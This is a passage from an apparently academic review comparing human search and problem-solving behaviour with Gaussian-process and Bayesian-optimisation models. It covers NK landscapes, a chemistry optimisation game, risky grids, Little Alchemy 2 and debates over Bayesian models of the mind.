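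People may also use more than one kind of similarity at once. Garvert, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal spatio-predictive cognitive maps adaptively guide reward generalization*, had 48 people walk around a virtual arena and learn where 12 monsters were. Participants chose their own routes, so they might not usually have met two nearby monsters in succession. Two days later, they repeatedly chose between two monsters for points, knowing that a monster's location determined its reward. The rewards also differed between two contexts, which the background colour indicated.

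The researchers compared three GPs. The first treated monsters as similar if they were close in the arena, the second if the participant had tended to meet them one after the other, and the third added the two kernels. For example, if two monsters had a correlation of 0.8 under the spatial kernel and 0.2 under the order kernel, weighting the kernels equally would give a correlation of 0.5. The researchers estimated that the combined GP described 68 per cent of the population, the spatial GP 23 per cent, the order GP 8 per cent, and a model that learned about each monster separately less than 1 per cent.

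The order in which people had met the monsters thus influenced their choices even though it had nothing to do with the rewards. Relying more on space was the better approach, and people who did so made smaller errors when rating monsters that had never appeared in the choice task. For monsters people had chosen and seen rewarded, a model that learned about each monster separately predicted their ratings best, which suggests that people use remembered results where they have them and generalise otherwise. These results support a particular kernel but provide little evidence about acquisition functions, because the models predicted choices from the difference in expected reward, with no bonus for uncertainty.

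The economics paper *Space Exploration* (2026) derives some properties of optimal search when the payoffs of different options are correlated, and tests them in an experiment. Participants largely followed the predictions and changed how they searched when the strength and pattern of the correlations changed. This is further evidence that people use similarity between options, but not that they use it the way a GP does.

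### NK landscapes

Management researchers have studied search over many yes/no features for longer, usually with NK landscapes. These are artificial problems, borrowed from biology, in which a design has N binary features. Each feature contributes an amount that depends on its own setting and the settings of K other features, and the design's value is the average of the N contributions.

The contributions are normally independent random numbers, one for each combination of the K + 1 settings involved. In the usual version, changing one feature replaces K + 1 of the contributions with new random numbers and leaves the other N − K − 1 as they were. The correlation between the old value and the new one is the share that stays the same:

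1 − (K + 1)/N

With ten features, this is 0.9 when K = 0, 0.5 when K = 4 and 0 when K = 9. At K = 9, the result for one design provides no information about any other. A GP with the right kernel then learns about each design separately, and no way of choosing among untried designs is better than picking at random.

At the other extreme, when K = 0, a searcher who tries one design and then changes each feature in turn needs only 11 noiseless tries to work out the best of the 1,024 designs. The correlation after d changes is 1 − d/N, so it falls linearly rather than by a fixed factor per change, as it does in the diffusion kernel. The kernel fits better at intermediate values of K. With K = 4, the correlation averages 0.22 after two random changes and 0.08 after three, close to the 0.25 and 0.125 that the kernel gives with ρ = 0.5.

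Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues (2019) give an example with N = 3 and K = 1 in *Human search in a fitness landscape*. The values below come from the contributions in that example, with a misprinted 66 read as 0.66. Each row pairs a design with its opposite.

| Design | Value | Opposite design | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.53 | 111 | 0.57 |
| 001 | 0.27 | 110 | 0.71 |
| 010 | 0.62 | 101 | 0.39 |
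| 011 | 0.74 | 100 | 0.92 |

Suppose a searcher changes one feature at a time and always moves to the best of the three neighbouring designs. This leads to the best design, 100, from half of the starting points and to 011 from the other half. At 011, changing any one feature gives a worse design, so the searcher gets stuck. Reaching 100 from there in one move would mean changing all three features.

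A GP searcher can escape a local optimum such as 011. Suppose it has tried 011 and its three neighbours, with ρ = 0.5, a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.17. The predicted value of 110 is 0.53. With β = 2, its UCB score is 0.78, the highest of any design and above the 0.74 already found at 011. The searcher tries 110, gets 0.71, and then tries 100. With β = 1, it would stay at 011.

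Researchers often measure a landscape's difficulty by the ratio of K to N. Vuculescu and colleagues argue that this ratio leaves out too much. A landscape may be deceptive, so that most improvements lead away from the best design, or it may have large flat areas where changes make no difference. A GP poorly describes someone who expects flat areas, because it gives zero probability to two different designs performing exactly equally well.

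One alternative they discuss is the correlation between a design's value and its distance from the best design. A problem counts as straightforward if this correlation is −0.15 or lower, and as misleading if it is 0.15 or higher. Even this measure can fail, as in the three-feature example, where the correlation of −0.27 counts as straightforward although the second-best design is the exact opposite of the best one.

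Vuculescu and colleagues also point out that difficulty depends on the moves a searcher considers. In the same example, someone who can change up to two features at once gets stuck only if they start at 011. A person who thinks of two features as a single part may treat changing both as one small step. In that case, a kernel that counts every feature separately would make their search look more adventurous than it is.

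### How people search NK landscapes

Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014), in *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, gave people a combinatorial task based on the NK model. People searched close to their current design after a success and gradually further away after failures. The complexity of the task did not directly affect how they searched, but it changed how often they succeeded or failed. They explored too much, giving up on local improvements too early. The researchers described this behaviour with simple decision rules.

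Searching nearer after success isn't by itself evidence for those rules over a GP, because a GP can also produce this pattern. With ten features, ρ = 0.5 and β = 1, the highest-scoring design differs from the first in one feature after a result of 1, and in all ten after a result of −1.

The two accounts differ after a series of failures. Suppose the searcher has a good design and one of its ten neighbours turns out badly. Under the diffusion kernel, the scores of the other nine neighbours don't change. Any two neighbours have a correlation of ρ², but each correlates with the original design at ρ, so once the result for that design is known, the remaining covariance between them is zero (ρ² − ρ × ρ = 0). If changes continue to turn out badly, a searcher with a low τ will therefore try all ten neighbours before moving further away. People moved away sooner, so the simple rule describes this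 pattern better.

A GP searcher could behave more like people if it treated the failures as evidence of a rugged landscape and lowered ρ. Near and distant designs would then have almost equal scores, and softmax would spread the choices more widely. But this requires updating the kernel during the search, and the models fitted to people keep it fixed. No published study seems to compare how well a GP and the simple rule predict the same people's choices on an NK landscape, so the case for the rule rests on the general pattern of search.

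People also decide whether to keep searching, which the standard loop leaves out. *Exploration and exploitation in complex search tasks* (Billinger, Srikanth and colleagues, 2021) examines this decision together with the choice of where to search.

Other experiments suggest that a rule based only on success and failure is too simple. In Vuculescu's *Searching far away from the lamp-post*, the landscape had a hierarchical pattern that people could discover. As they learned more about it, they began to make distant moves that fitted the pattern, in addition to small changes and random jumps. Vuculescu explained the results with a simulation of searchers who can make all three kinds of move.

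Bergenholtz and colleagues used the same kind of task in three studies with 375 people. Those with better sustained attention, executive function and overall cognitive ability searched more locally and made fewer random jumps, differences that a single rule for everyone would miss.

Bergenholtz and colleagues also write that distant moves on an NK landscape are necessarily undirected, because the landscape has no meaningful structure to learn. This is true when K = N − 1 but not when K is small. At K = 0, a searcher who has tested each feature separately can reach the best design in one move by changing all the harmful features. Under a GP model this move is sensible, but it would count as a long jump on a measure that uses only the number of changed features. To tell directed long moves from undirected ones, a researcher has to look at which features the person changed and what they had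 already learned about them.

### Chemists against the algorithm

Studies of professionals mostly compare how quickly people and algorithms find good designs. The best-known example is by Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*. They ran one reaction in the laboratory under 1,728 combinations of ligand, base, solvent, temperature and concentration. They then turned the results into an online game in which 50 chemists and engineers looked for the highest yield. Players chose up to 100 experiments in batches of five and saw the real yields after each batch.

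The algorithm used a GP with expected improvement and started from five random experiments. To measure the similarity of ligands and other chemicals, Shields and colleagues described each one by properties calculated from quantum mechanics, so a result for one ligand affected predictions for similar ligands more than for others. The simplest method gives every chemical its own column, with a 1 if the reaction uses it and a 0 otherwise. This would have made all ligands equally different from one another, and the smooth kernel would again have lowered the correlation by a fixed factor for every component that differs.

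Chemical descriptions don't guarantee good generalisation. When the researchers later tested models on two ligands that weren't in the data, the best model predicted yields well for one (R² = 0.88). Every model did poorly on the other, mostly because the predicted yields were too high.

In the game, the players' first choices were better than the random ones the algorithm started with, but after the fifth batch the algorithm was ahead on average. Every run of the algorithm reached the highest yield, while 28 of the 50 players got within 1 per cent of it. The best three sets of conditions all used the same unconventional ligand, and Shields and colleagues suggest that experts may have preferred ligands familiar from related reactions.

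Many players stopped early, which complicates the comparison. Shields and colleagues therefore compared the players with the algorithm under two extreme assumptions. If players who stopped would never have improved, the algorithm was significantly better after the fifth batch. If they would all have reached 100 per cent in their next batch, there was no significant difference. The second assumption is very generous to the players, so the algorithm's advantage is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The algorithm also had some preparation, because the researchers had chosen its settings using data from six other reactions.

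Starting the algorithm with the players' first choices gave it an early advantage that soon disappeared. The chemists' knowledge therefore helped in choosing the first five experiments but made little difference to the final yield.

None of this tests whether Bayesian optimisation describes how chemists choose. Shields and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is more efficient and consistent than people, which if anything suggests that the two search differently. A chemist who avoids an unusual ligand and a GP searcher who tries it may both be responding sensibly to what they know. The difference in their results doesn't show whether the chemist generalises differently, cares less about uncertainty or stops sooner.

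There is very little evidence about individual choices in spaces with many variables. The graph and pattern experiments had 64 options and no more than two features, and Garvert and colleagues used 12 monsters. Sexton and Ren fit 31 variables in ecoRacer, but only for two players and without predicting held-out runs. There seems to be no study in which a GP model predicted engineers' or chemists' choices in a space of this size better than simple alternative models did.

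Shields and colleagues published every player's choices, so the data for one such study already exist. A researcher could give the model each player's results so far, calculate the probability it assigns to the player's next batch, and compare a kernel based on chemical properties with one that only counts differing components. The alternative models should include one that keeps the best conditions and varies one component, and another that starts with familiar ligands. The main difficulty is that players chose five experiments at a time. There are about 130 trillion possible batches, and a good batch covers different possibilities, so the model would need a rule for choosing a set of experiments as well as a score for each one.

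## Where human search departs from the model

The standard loop always tries another option, uses every result so far and measures similarity with a fixed kernel. People often depart from all three. Some of the departures below can be modelled by adding only a new acquisition function or an extra term. Others change what the options are or which ones count as similar, which the researcher sets before the search begins in the standard model.

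### Deciding when to stop

In Bayesian optimisation, a simple stopping rule for a searcher who looks one try ahead is to stop when the largest expected improvement (EI) is smaller than the amount each try deducts from the payoff. Suppose that amount is 0.08 in the four-position example. After the first result the largest EI is 0.16, so the searcher tries position 1. The search continues if that try yields 1.2, because the largest EI is then 0.09, but ends if it yields 0.2, because the largest EI is then 0.07.

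This rule ignores the chance that one try will make later ones more valuable. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) points out that most methods for planning a series of experiments fix the number in advance or continue until a budget runs out. It adds that adding a "stop" option isn't enough, because the decision to continue and the choice of the next experiment have to be made together.

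People also stop for reasons unrelated to a score. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, a game without points or prizes in which players combine elements such as water and fire to create new ones. The average player made 158 attempts, but 16 players made more than 10,000. Players were more likely to continue after creating elements that could lead to many others, and more likely to quit after creating one that could lead to few. The effect on quitting did not clearly recur in a smaller experiment.

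Leaving the decision to stop out of the model does little harm to estimates of ℓ and β from single choices, provided that people stop because of results that are also in the model's data. The omission matters more when whole searches are compared, as in the chemistry game, which many players left early.

### Forgetting earlier results

The GP model assumes that people remember every result perfectly. Many experiments make this easy by keeping earlier results on the screen, so they reveal little about how people search when they have to rely on memory.

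A researcher who assumes perfect memory can mistake forgetting for a preference for exploration. Suppose a searcher on the four-position line has seen 1 at position 0 and 0.2 at position 1. With ℓ = 1, β = 1 and τ = 0.1, a searcher who remembers both results usually returns to position 0 and chooses position 3 with probability 0.30. One who has forgotten the first result chooses position 3 with probability 0.58. The researcher could explain that choice by raising β to 1.5, which gives position 3 a probability of 0.98 under perfect memory.

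A simple way to add forgetting to the model is to give older results a larger noise variance, so that they gradually lose influence. To check that the extra noise represents forgetting, a researcher could hide earlier results from half of the participants. If it does, the noise should grow mainly in that group as results get older.

People may also track uncertainty more crudely than a GP does. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration* describes a model for a task with four final options. Instead of full Bayesian tracking of uncertainty, the model assumes that a person counts how many of the other options they have sampled since last choosing a given option. The count resets to zero when they choose that option again, so it ignores how much they had already learned about it.

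Little Alchemy 2 players showed a different recency effect, tending to reuse elements they had just used. This was partly because unsuccessful elements stayed in the play area, but Brändle and colleagues also found the tendency in a version without a play area. Such repetition could come from memory or habit, and it is hard to tell which from choices alone.

### Changing one variable at a time

In *Synergistic human-agent methods for deriving effective search strategies* (2015), Egan, Cagan and colleagues gave 31 engineering students three design tasks based on myosin, the protein that drives muscles. Each design had four settings with five possible values each, making 625 possible designs, and students could test ten. They replaced the biological names with labels such as "Input A", so knowledge of muscles did not help.

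One student's first five designs all broke a constraint. From the fifth onwards, the student always changed a single setting of the best design so far. The eighth design scored 0.58, where 1 is the best possible. Lowering one setting from 3 to 1 then broke a constraint, so the student finished by trying 2, which scored 0.72.

Students changed a single setting between designs far more often than a random searcher did. Random choice rarely produces such changes, because only 16 of the other 624 designs differ from a given one in a single setting. On the easiest and hardest tasks, the best quarter of searches contained more of these changes than the worst quarter. On the task of middle difficulty there was no significant difference, and simulated searchers that changed one setting at a time did worse than random search. Egan and colleagues suggest that this task had many local optima, so exploring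 widely first worked better.

A searcher who changes one setting at a time knows what caused the change in the result. A GP doesn't require isolated changes, because it can learn from several made at once. The smooth kernel also depends on overall distance, so changing one setting by two steps counts as a bigger move than changing two settings by one step each. A fit might therefore represent someone who carefully changes one setting at a time as making fairly adventurous jumps.

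One possible repair is to subtract a penalty from each option's score for every setting that differs from the best design so far. Egan and colleagues didn't fit a GP, so nobody has tested this repair on their data. The repair would also leave out part of the strategy used by their most successful simulated searchers, which first tested each setting separately, then used what they had learned to choose the direction of later changes.

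### Avoiding dangerous options

The UCB rule favours uncertain options, but people have good reason to avoid them when one bad result can end the search. Schulz, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments*, using a version of the grid task in which any result below a threshold ended the round.

In the first experiment, 61 people chose among 21 positions on a line. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the positions fell below the threshold, depending on the group. In the second experiment, 62 people searched 11 × 11 grids, with five ordinary rounds and five risky ones.

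The researchers compared UCB and PI with two cautious rules. One subtracts the uncertainty bonus instead of adding it. The other scores an option by its probability of being safe, where h is the threshold:

PS(x) = Φ((m(x) − h)/s(x))

Suppose the threshold is 50. A tile with a predicted reward of 60 and a standard deviation of 2 is almost certainly safe, while a tile with a predicted reward of 80 and a standard deviation of 20 has a 93 per cent chance of being safe. The rule therefore ranks the first tile higher, whereas UCB with β = 1 ranks the second higher, with a score of 100 against 62.

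In risky rounds, the probability of being safe predicted choices better than any other rule. In ordinary rounds, the rules did not differ significantly in how well they predicted choices when they used a GP. The fitted length-scale was similar in both kinds of round, which supports the researchers' conclusion that danger changed how people chose but left their generalisation much the same. The safety rule keeps the model simple because the task supplies the threshold and there is no exploration weight to estimate. Fitting UCB instead, with β required to be positive, would probably give a cautious person a β close to zero and make them look greedy.

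The first experiment is harder to interpret. The median ℓ was about 1.5 and the true value 0.7, both converted to the formula used here, so people seemed to generalise too widely, the opposite of the usual finding on grids. Yet a model that learned about each position separately predicted their choices just as well. The prior mean of zero may have inflated the estimate of ℓ. If the researchers kept rewards on their original scale of 0 to 10, every untried position would have looked unsafe at first, and only a large ℓ could explain why people tried new ones.

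Even the best model was less cautious than people, falling below the threshold more often in simulations. On the line, people also earned more points than the model, so their caution didn't lower their scores. On the grid, the model made riskier choices early on and finished the round slightly ahead.

People may avoid uncertainty even without such a threshold. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants who explored decks of cards to learn how many were orange sometimes approached uncertainty and sometimes avoided it. A model with a single β would average the two tendencies and could make uncertainty seem to hardly matter.

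### Carrying a rule to the next problem

A GP with a fixed kernel carries nothing over from one problem to the next, whereas people can learn what a family of problems has in common. Naito, Katahira and Kameda (2022), in *Insights about the common generative rule underlying an information foraging task*, looked for such learning in 121 people who searched six grids of 165 tiles, with 25 clicks per grid. The rewards on all six grids came from a GP with the same length-scale. Forty-seven people searched alone and 74 worked in pairs. Members of a pair saw where their partner had just clicked but not the reward.

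People in pairs improved from grid to grid and settled on good tiles sooner, while people who worked alone did not improve in this way. The fitted length-scale parameter had a median of 1.59 in pairs and 1.86 among solo searchers, compared with a true value of 1.5. Naito and colleagues conclude that working in pairs helped people understand how the grids were made.

The estimates don't show this learning directly, because each covers all six grids. The researchers tried to fit the first three and last three grids separately, but 75 clicks were too few. The models also differed, in that the one for pairs included a bonus for tiles near the partner's last click, calculated with a smooth kernel. If that kernel shared the fitted length-scale, two people who kept clicking near each other could have similar estimates without having learned the same thing about the rewards.

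A modified GP could learn ℓ across problems by starting each grid with its beliefs about ℓ from the previous grids. But people may carry over something other than ℓ. *Abstract strategy learning underlies flexible transfer in physical problem solving* reports three experiments in which people consistently learned strategies rather than generally better models of the world, and transferred those strategies selectively. Someone who has learned to "test the corners first" may search a new grid faster with the same ℓ as before.

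### Using knowledge of physics

In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019), 94 people played a computer game in which they tried to get a red object into a green area. On each attempt, they could place only one of three objects in the scene, and everything then moved under gravity and collisions alone. They solved 81 per cent of the levels and needed 4.5 attempts on average.

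People's first attempts are the clearest problem for the standard model. Some levels came in nearly identical pairs, and in four of the six pairs first attempts differed between the two versions. People making a first attempt had no results to learn from, so they must have used what they saw. A GP with a constant prior mean and variance gives every first move the same score.

Allen and colleagues model these players without a GP. Their model proposes actions above or below a movable object, simulates each one four times in a slightly noisy physics engine, and acts once a simulated result is good enough. If none is good enough after more than five proposals, it tries the best one so far. Both simulated and real results change which actions it proposes next. The model's average number of attempts per level correlated with people's at 0.71.

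Dasgupta, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to act by integrating mental simulations and physical experiments*, put the same kind of knowledge inside a GP. Their participants had one scoring shot at a target and could practise first, but practice shots and thinking time both cost points. The model learns how likely each angle θ is to succeed from imagined and real shots together, using the kernel

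k(θ, θ′) = k₁(θ, θ′) + δ(θ) δ(θ′) k₂(θ, θ′)

where δ is 1 for a real shot and 0 for an imagined one. Two real shots share both parts of the kernel, while an imagined shot shares only the first part with any other. The model divides the information it expects from each kind of shot by the cost of that shot, then takes the better deal. It stops when more information would add little or when success is likely enough.

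This model explained much of the variation in practice shots between problems, with a correlation of 0.68. It also assigned people's scoring shots about twice the probability, on average, that a version without imagination did. That version fit so poorly that its best predictions were spread over most of the circle.

The model's account of costs fit people's behaviour less well. Doubling the price of practice shots had no clear effect on how many shots people took. Across problems, thinking time and the number of practice shots had a correlation of 0.93, whereas the model predicted almost no relation between them.

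### Steering an optimiser

People sometimes supply results to a search algorithm instead of choosing the options themselves. Designers of these systems usually assume that people answer honestly. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) showed 21 people a curve that a Bayesian-optimisation algorithm couldn't see. The algorithm chose a point and the person told it a height, with the shared goal of finding the curve's highest point.

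Suppose you know that position 2 on the four-position line is the best. The algorithm has recorded a value of 1 at position 0 and now queries position 1, where the true value is 0.2. A truthful answer would send it back to position 0, so the false answer 1.2 is more useful because it moves the algorithm on to position 2.

Participants gave many answers of this kind, and the algorithm found high points faster than with true values. Participants could already see the curve, so this doesn't show that people search better than Bayesian optimisation. They could also see the algorithm's predictions, and a small pilot suggested that people steered the algorithm much less well without them.

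A GP fitted to these answers would represent what people wanted the algorithm to do next, which may differ greatly from what they believed about the curve. Capturing how people steer the algorithm requires a second model, in which the person predicts how it will respond to each possible answer. Colella and colleagues call for such models but don't fit one.

### Opening up new options

In most search experiments, trying one option doesn't change what the searcher can try later, but in Little Alchemy 2, players can use every new element in later combinations. They start with four elements and can create up to 720. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, so random attempts seldom succeed.

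Brändle and colleagues measured an element's "empowerment" by the number of others it can lead to. Combining clay with life makes a human, which leads to 83 elements, while combining space with life makes an alien, which leads to one. Players don't know these numbers, so the researchers trained neural networks on word meanings and part of the game to predict what untested combinations would produce.

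Empowerment predicted players' choices better than a preference for elements they had seldom used (regression coefficients of 0.38 and 0.22). Some of this advantage arises because a combination must work before it can lead to further combinations. When the researchers compared only pairs of combinations that both worked or both failed, empowerment still had an effect, but its coefficient was only 0.08. That test used the game's true combinations instead of the networks' predictions, so the 0.08 is not strictly comparable with the 0.38.

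In a smaller version of the game, 97 people again favoured empowering combinations. Another 98 people played the same game with scrambled pictures and meaningless names, and the preference disappeared. People evidently used their knowledge of the world to guess what an element might be good for.

The rival model in this study based its uncertainty bonus on how often a player had used each element, not on a GP, so the result doesn't rule out a GP that generalises from the meanings of words. Such a GP would still need a different acquisition function. EI and UCB score an option by its own result, so choosing an option that is worthless in itself but opens up others would look like exploration for its own sake. To distinguish the two, the model would have to plan several steps ahead in a space that grows as it searches.

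### Changing the description of the problem

Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* gave the classic account of search in problem-solving. A solver works in a "problem space" of possible states and the moves between them. To choose a move, the solver may look for an important difference between the current state and the goal, then set a subgoal of removing it. Like the Bayesian optimisation model, this account treats thought as search. But the problem space is the solver's own representation of the task, which may differ from another solver's and may change within an hour.

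In a well-known puzzle, people must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. Most people start by trying arrangements. None works, because each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners are the same colour. In an experiment published in 1990, Kaplan and Simon found that people solved the puzzle sooner when the squares carried the words "bread" and "butter" than when the board was blank, because the words drew attention to the pairing. A GP that generalised between arrangements could learn which ones leave few squares uncovered, but it would never reach the proof that no arrangement works.

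A new description can also help in an ordinary search for a high score. In the earlier landscape of eight designs, each of the three yes/no features could be the colour of one part of a product, with 0 for light and 1 for dark. A designer may instead describe a design by the colour of the first part and whether each of the other two contrasts with it. In this new code, the first digit stays the same and each other digit is 1 if that part differs from the first.

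| Design | New code | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 0.53 |
| 001 | 001 | 0.27 |
| 010 | 010 | 0.62 |
| 011 | 011 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 111 | 0.92 |
| 101 | 110 | 0.39 |
| 110 | 101 | 0.71 |
| 111 | 100 | 0.57 |

In the old description, the two best designs, 100 and 011, differ in all three digits. In the new one they differ in only one, because both have a first part that contrasts with the other two. The designer can keep that contrast and swap the colours by changing a single digit. Someone who changes one digit at a time and always moves to the best neighbour gets stuck at 011 from half of the starting points in the old description, but reaches 100 from all eight in the new one.

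A GP searcher also benefits from the new description. Suppose it has tried 011 and its three old neighbours, with ρ = 0.5, β = 1 and the same prior as before. Under the old description, the predicted value of 100 is 0.43 and its UCB score is 0.59, so the searcher stays at 011. Under the new description, the same four results give 100 a predicted value of 0.65 and a score of 0.79, the highest of any design, so the searcher moves straight to it.

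Under the old kernel, this move is a jump across the whole space, and design 100 has the highest score only if β is above about 3.7. A researcher who fitted that kernel would therefore either describe a person with an ordinary interest in uncertainty as an extreme explorer, or treat the best move of the session as noise and raise τ.

Allen and colleagues observed similar changes in their game. In one level, a player first seemed to treat a tool as a bridge for the ball to roll across. When this failed, the player realised that the ball needed a push, took several more attempts to find out how to hook the tool round a ledge, and then made small adjustments until it worked. Their model can switch strategies by occasionally drawing a new action from its prior, but that prior never changes. The model can therefore find an unusual action without redescribing the problem. *Learning to act with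 objects, relations and physics* gives more weight to redescription, attributing the efficiency of human search to structured sets of actions that a little experience can transform.

Splitting a problem into parts is easier to express in a GP. If two halves of a ten-feature design don't affect each other, someone who works on each half separately compares at most 64 half-designs instead of 1,024 complete designs. A GP can represent this independence by summing two kernels, one for each half. Two designs with the same first half then have a correlation of at least 0.5, however different their second halves are.

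This kernel also explains some of the behaviour. After a result of 1, with a prior mean of 0 and β = 1, replacing one half with something completely unfamiliar has a UCB score of 1.37, while replacing both has a score of 1.00, so the searcher changes one half at a time. But a person may decide to finish the engine before thinking about the body, even when the body offers larger gains. Finishing the engine first is a subgoal in Newell and Simon's sense, which the standard loop does not represent.

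### Testing hypotheses

Redescription is one reason to consider models in which people test explicit ideas. A GP averages over all the functions that fit the results so far, and its predictions usually shift a little after each new result. Someone testing a single hypothesis may ignore the alternatives, then change their mind all at once when the hypothesis fails.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes people looking for the recipes of potions. Many combined the first ingredient with the second, then with the third, then with the fourth, following the order on the screen. They did this about 13 times on average, though the number varied greatly between people. None of the language models in the study searched in this orderly way, even when the researchers shortened the models' memory to be closer to a person's.

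A GP would probably also miss the pattern of testing pairs in screen order. If six untried pairs look equally promising, softmax gives each the same probability, so any particular order for the first three has a 1 in 120 chance. Adding a preference for screen order would fix this, but that preference is unrelated to how promising a pair is. Following screen order may help people remember what they have already tested.

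Another recent approach, in *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity*, describes people's choices without assuming UCB, using symbolic functions for the value of gathering information. Although the researchers had developed these functions for a different task, the functions predicted the choices of 89 people between two options better than UCB did. This gives reason to doubt the form of UCB's uncertainty bonus, but the UCB model in this comparison counted samples and did not generalise between options.

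None of these comparisons includes a GP, and no published study seems to have fitted both a GP and a hypothesis-testing model to the same people's search trajectories. The evidence that people test hypotheses is therefore stronger than the evidence that hypothesis-testing models predict search better than a GP does. A fair test would use a task in which both models make definite predictions, such as one where a single surprising result refutes a rule. The GP should then predict that most people's choices change gradually, while the hypothesis-testing model should predict an abrupt switch.

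### How much a richer model can absorb

Defenders of the GP model can reply that many of these departures are problems with one simple version of it. The model can represent physical knowledge through imagined results or the prior mean, caution through the acquisition function, and the effort of changing many settings through a penalty. Even the new description of the eight designs corresponds to a valid kernel.

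Adding a part to the model explains a departure convincingly when that part comes from somewhere other than the choices it has to explain. Two models meet this condition, and both could easily have failed to match people's choices. In the risky grids, the threshold came from the instructions. In the shooting task, the physics component came from earlier research, and Dasgupta and colleagues fitted the rest of the model to the number of practice shots before checking it against where people aimed their scoring shots.

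With no such restriction, the reply proves too much. Let p(x) be any set of choice probabilities above zero, and give each option the cost

cost(x) = UCB(x) − τ ln p(x)

If the model subtracts a penalty of UCB(x) − τ ln p(x) from the UCB score of each option x, where p(x) is the probability that a person chooses x and τ is the softmax temperature, the result is τ ln p(x), which softmax turns back into p(x). A model whose penalty can take any value on any try can therefore reproduce any behaviour, whatever its kernel and β, so it only redescribes the data.

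A kernel chosen after the fact has a similar problem. There are 840 ways to arrange eight designs on the corners of a cube, and any given pair of designs are neighbours in 360 of them. A researcher who sees someone jump from one design to another can therefore always find a description that makes the jump a small step. The new colour code explains the jump from 011 to 100 only if there is independent evidence that the designer had begun to think in terms of contrast.

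Researchers could collect that evidence by asking each designer to group similar designs before the search and again partway through. They would build one kernel from each grouping and use each kernel to predict the choices made after the second grouping. If the designer has changed the description, the second kernel should predict those choices better, with no change in β or τ.

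## What a good fit says about problem-solving

A model that predicts someone's choices may describe the problem they are solving, the steps they take to solve it, or neither. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem from the steps in his 1982 book *Vision*. An account at his computational level describes what problem a system solves and what a good solution would be. An account at his algorithmic level describes how the system represents information and processes it.

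*How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2012) repeats Marr's comparison with bird flight. Aerodynamics explains what a wing has to do to keep a bird in the air, but not how bones and muscles do it. A physicist's model of flight and a biologist's model of the wing can both be right, so a better fit for one is no reason to reject the other.

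In a search task, a computational account might be that nearby tiles have similar rewards, so a tile beside a good one is worth trying. People could act on this by combining all their results in a matrix, or by remembering the best tile and clicking next to it. One reviewer of Borji and Itti objected to the phrase "humans may use GP" because the experiments provided no evidence about which mental process people used. The reviewer preferred to say that a GP model can predict people's clicks.

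A fitted search model isn't quite a computational account either, because researchers choose ℓ, β and τ to match people's behaviour instead of deriving an ideal solution from the problem. On Wu and colleagues' grids, for example, the fitted ℓ was shorter than the true one. UCB also ignores the number of clicks left, and softmax adds randomness that an ideal searcher wouldn't need. The fit is better read as a description of the behaviour that any proposed process has to reproduce, such as generalising over short distances and favouring uncertain options to a particular degree.

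### The cost of the calculation

A common objection to the GP as an account of the process is that it requires too much computation. Exact GP inference involves inverting a matrix with one row for each result. The work grows with the cube of the number of results, so doubling the number of results multiplies the work by about eight.

With 25 results, the inversion takes about 25³, or 16,000, multiplications. Calculating the uncertainty for all 64 tiles of an 8 × 8 grid takes another 64 × 25², or 40,000. A computer does this almost instantly, so the cubic growth matters little until there are thousands of results. But people don't do 56,000 multiplications in their heads before each click, and the brain may not perform a calculation that is easy for a computer.

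A better reply is that cheaper methods make nearly the same predictions. The GP's predicted mean (with a prior mean of zero) is a sum of similarities to the tried options:

m(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The inverse matrix is only one way to find the weights wᵢ. A searcher could instead go back over the remembered results one at a time, adjusting the weight of each until the sum reproduces that result. Without noise, repeated passes always converge to the GP's exact weights.

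The searcher on the four-position line has seen 1 at position 0 and 1.2 at position 1. With ℓ = 1, the exact prediction for position 2 is 0.63. One pass through the two results gives 0.50, two passes give 0.58, and three give 0.61.

Uncertainty is harder to calculate this way, but the searcher could base it on the nearest tried option alone. The standard deviation at position 2 is then 0.80, while the exact value is 0.74. With β = 1 and τ = 0.1, a searcher who uses three passes and this shortcut chooses position 2 with probability 0.82, compared with 0.77 for an exact GP searcher. A researcher would need about 200 choices like this one for the data to favour the right searcher by ten to one.

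Griffiths and colleagues cite a more general result by Shi and colleagues (2010), who showed that an exemplar model can approximate certain kinds of Bayesian inference. In such a model, a person stores past events and responds to a new one according to its similarity to them, and nothing in this process looks like Bayes' rule. These methods overcome the objection that a GP requires too much computation, but they also show that people's choices are weak evidence about the process behind them, since quite different procedures can produce almost the same choices.

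### The dispute over Bayesian models of the mind

Psychologists were arguing about this long before they began fitting GPs to search. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised "Bayesian Fundamentalism", their term for explaining behaviour through a rational analysis of the task with little attention to mental processes. They recommended a "Bayesian Enlightenment" that would take those processes seriously. Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that no such fundamentalism exists, because Bayesian researchers already study algorithms and neural circuits and compare several models.

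Both descriptions are partly true of the research on search. Chater and colleagues say Bayesian researchers compare models, and Wu and colleagues compared 27. But nearly all of those models combine a way of learning with a way of scoring every tile, and don't describe which results a person recalls or the order in which they consider the tiles. Jones and Love wanted that kind of detail.

Bowers and Davis argue in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that researchers can change the prior, the likelihood or the utility function after seeing the data, so a Bayesian model can make almost any behaviour look optimal. They add that researchers seldom compare Bayesian models with simpler non-Bayesian ones, which often predict much the same behaviour.

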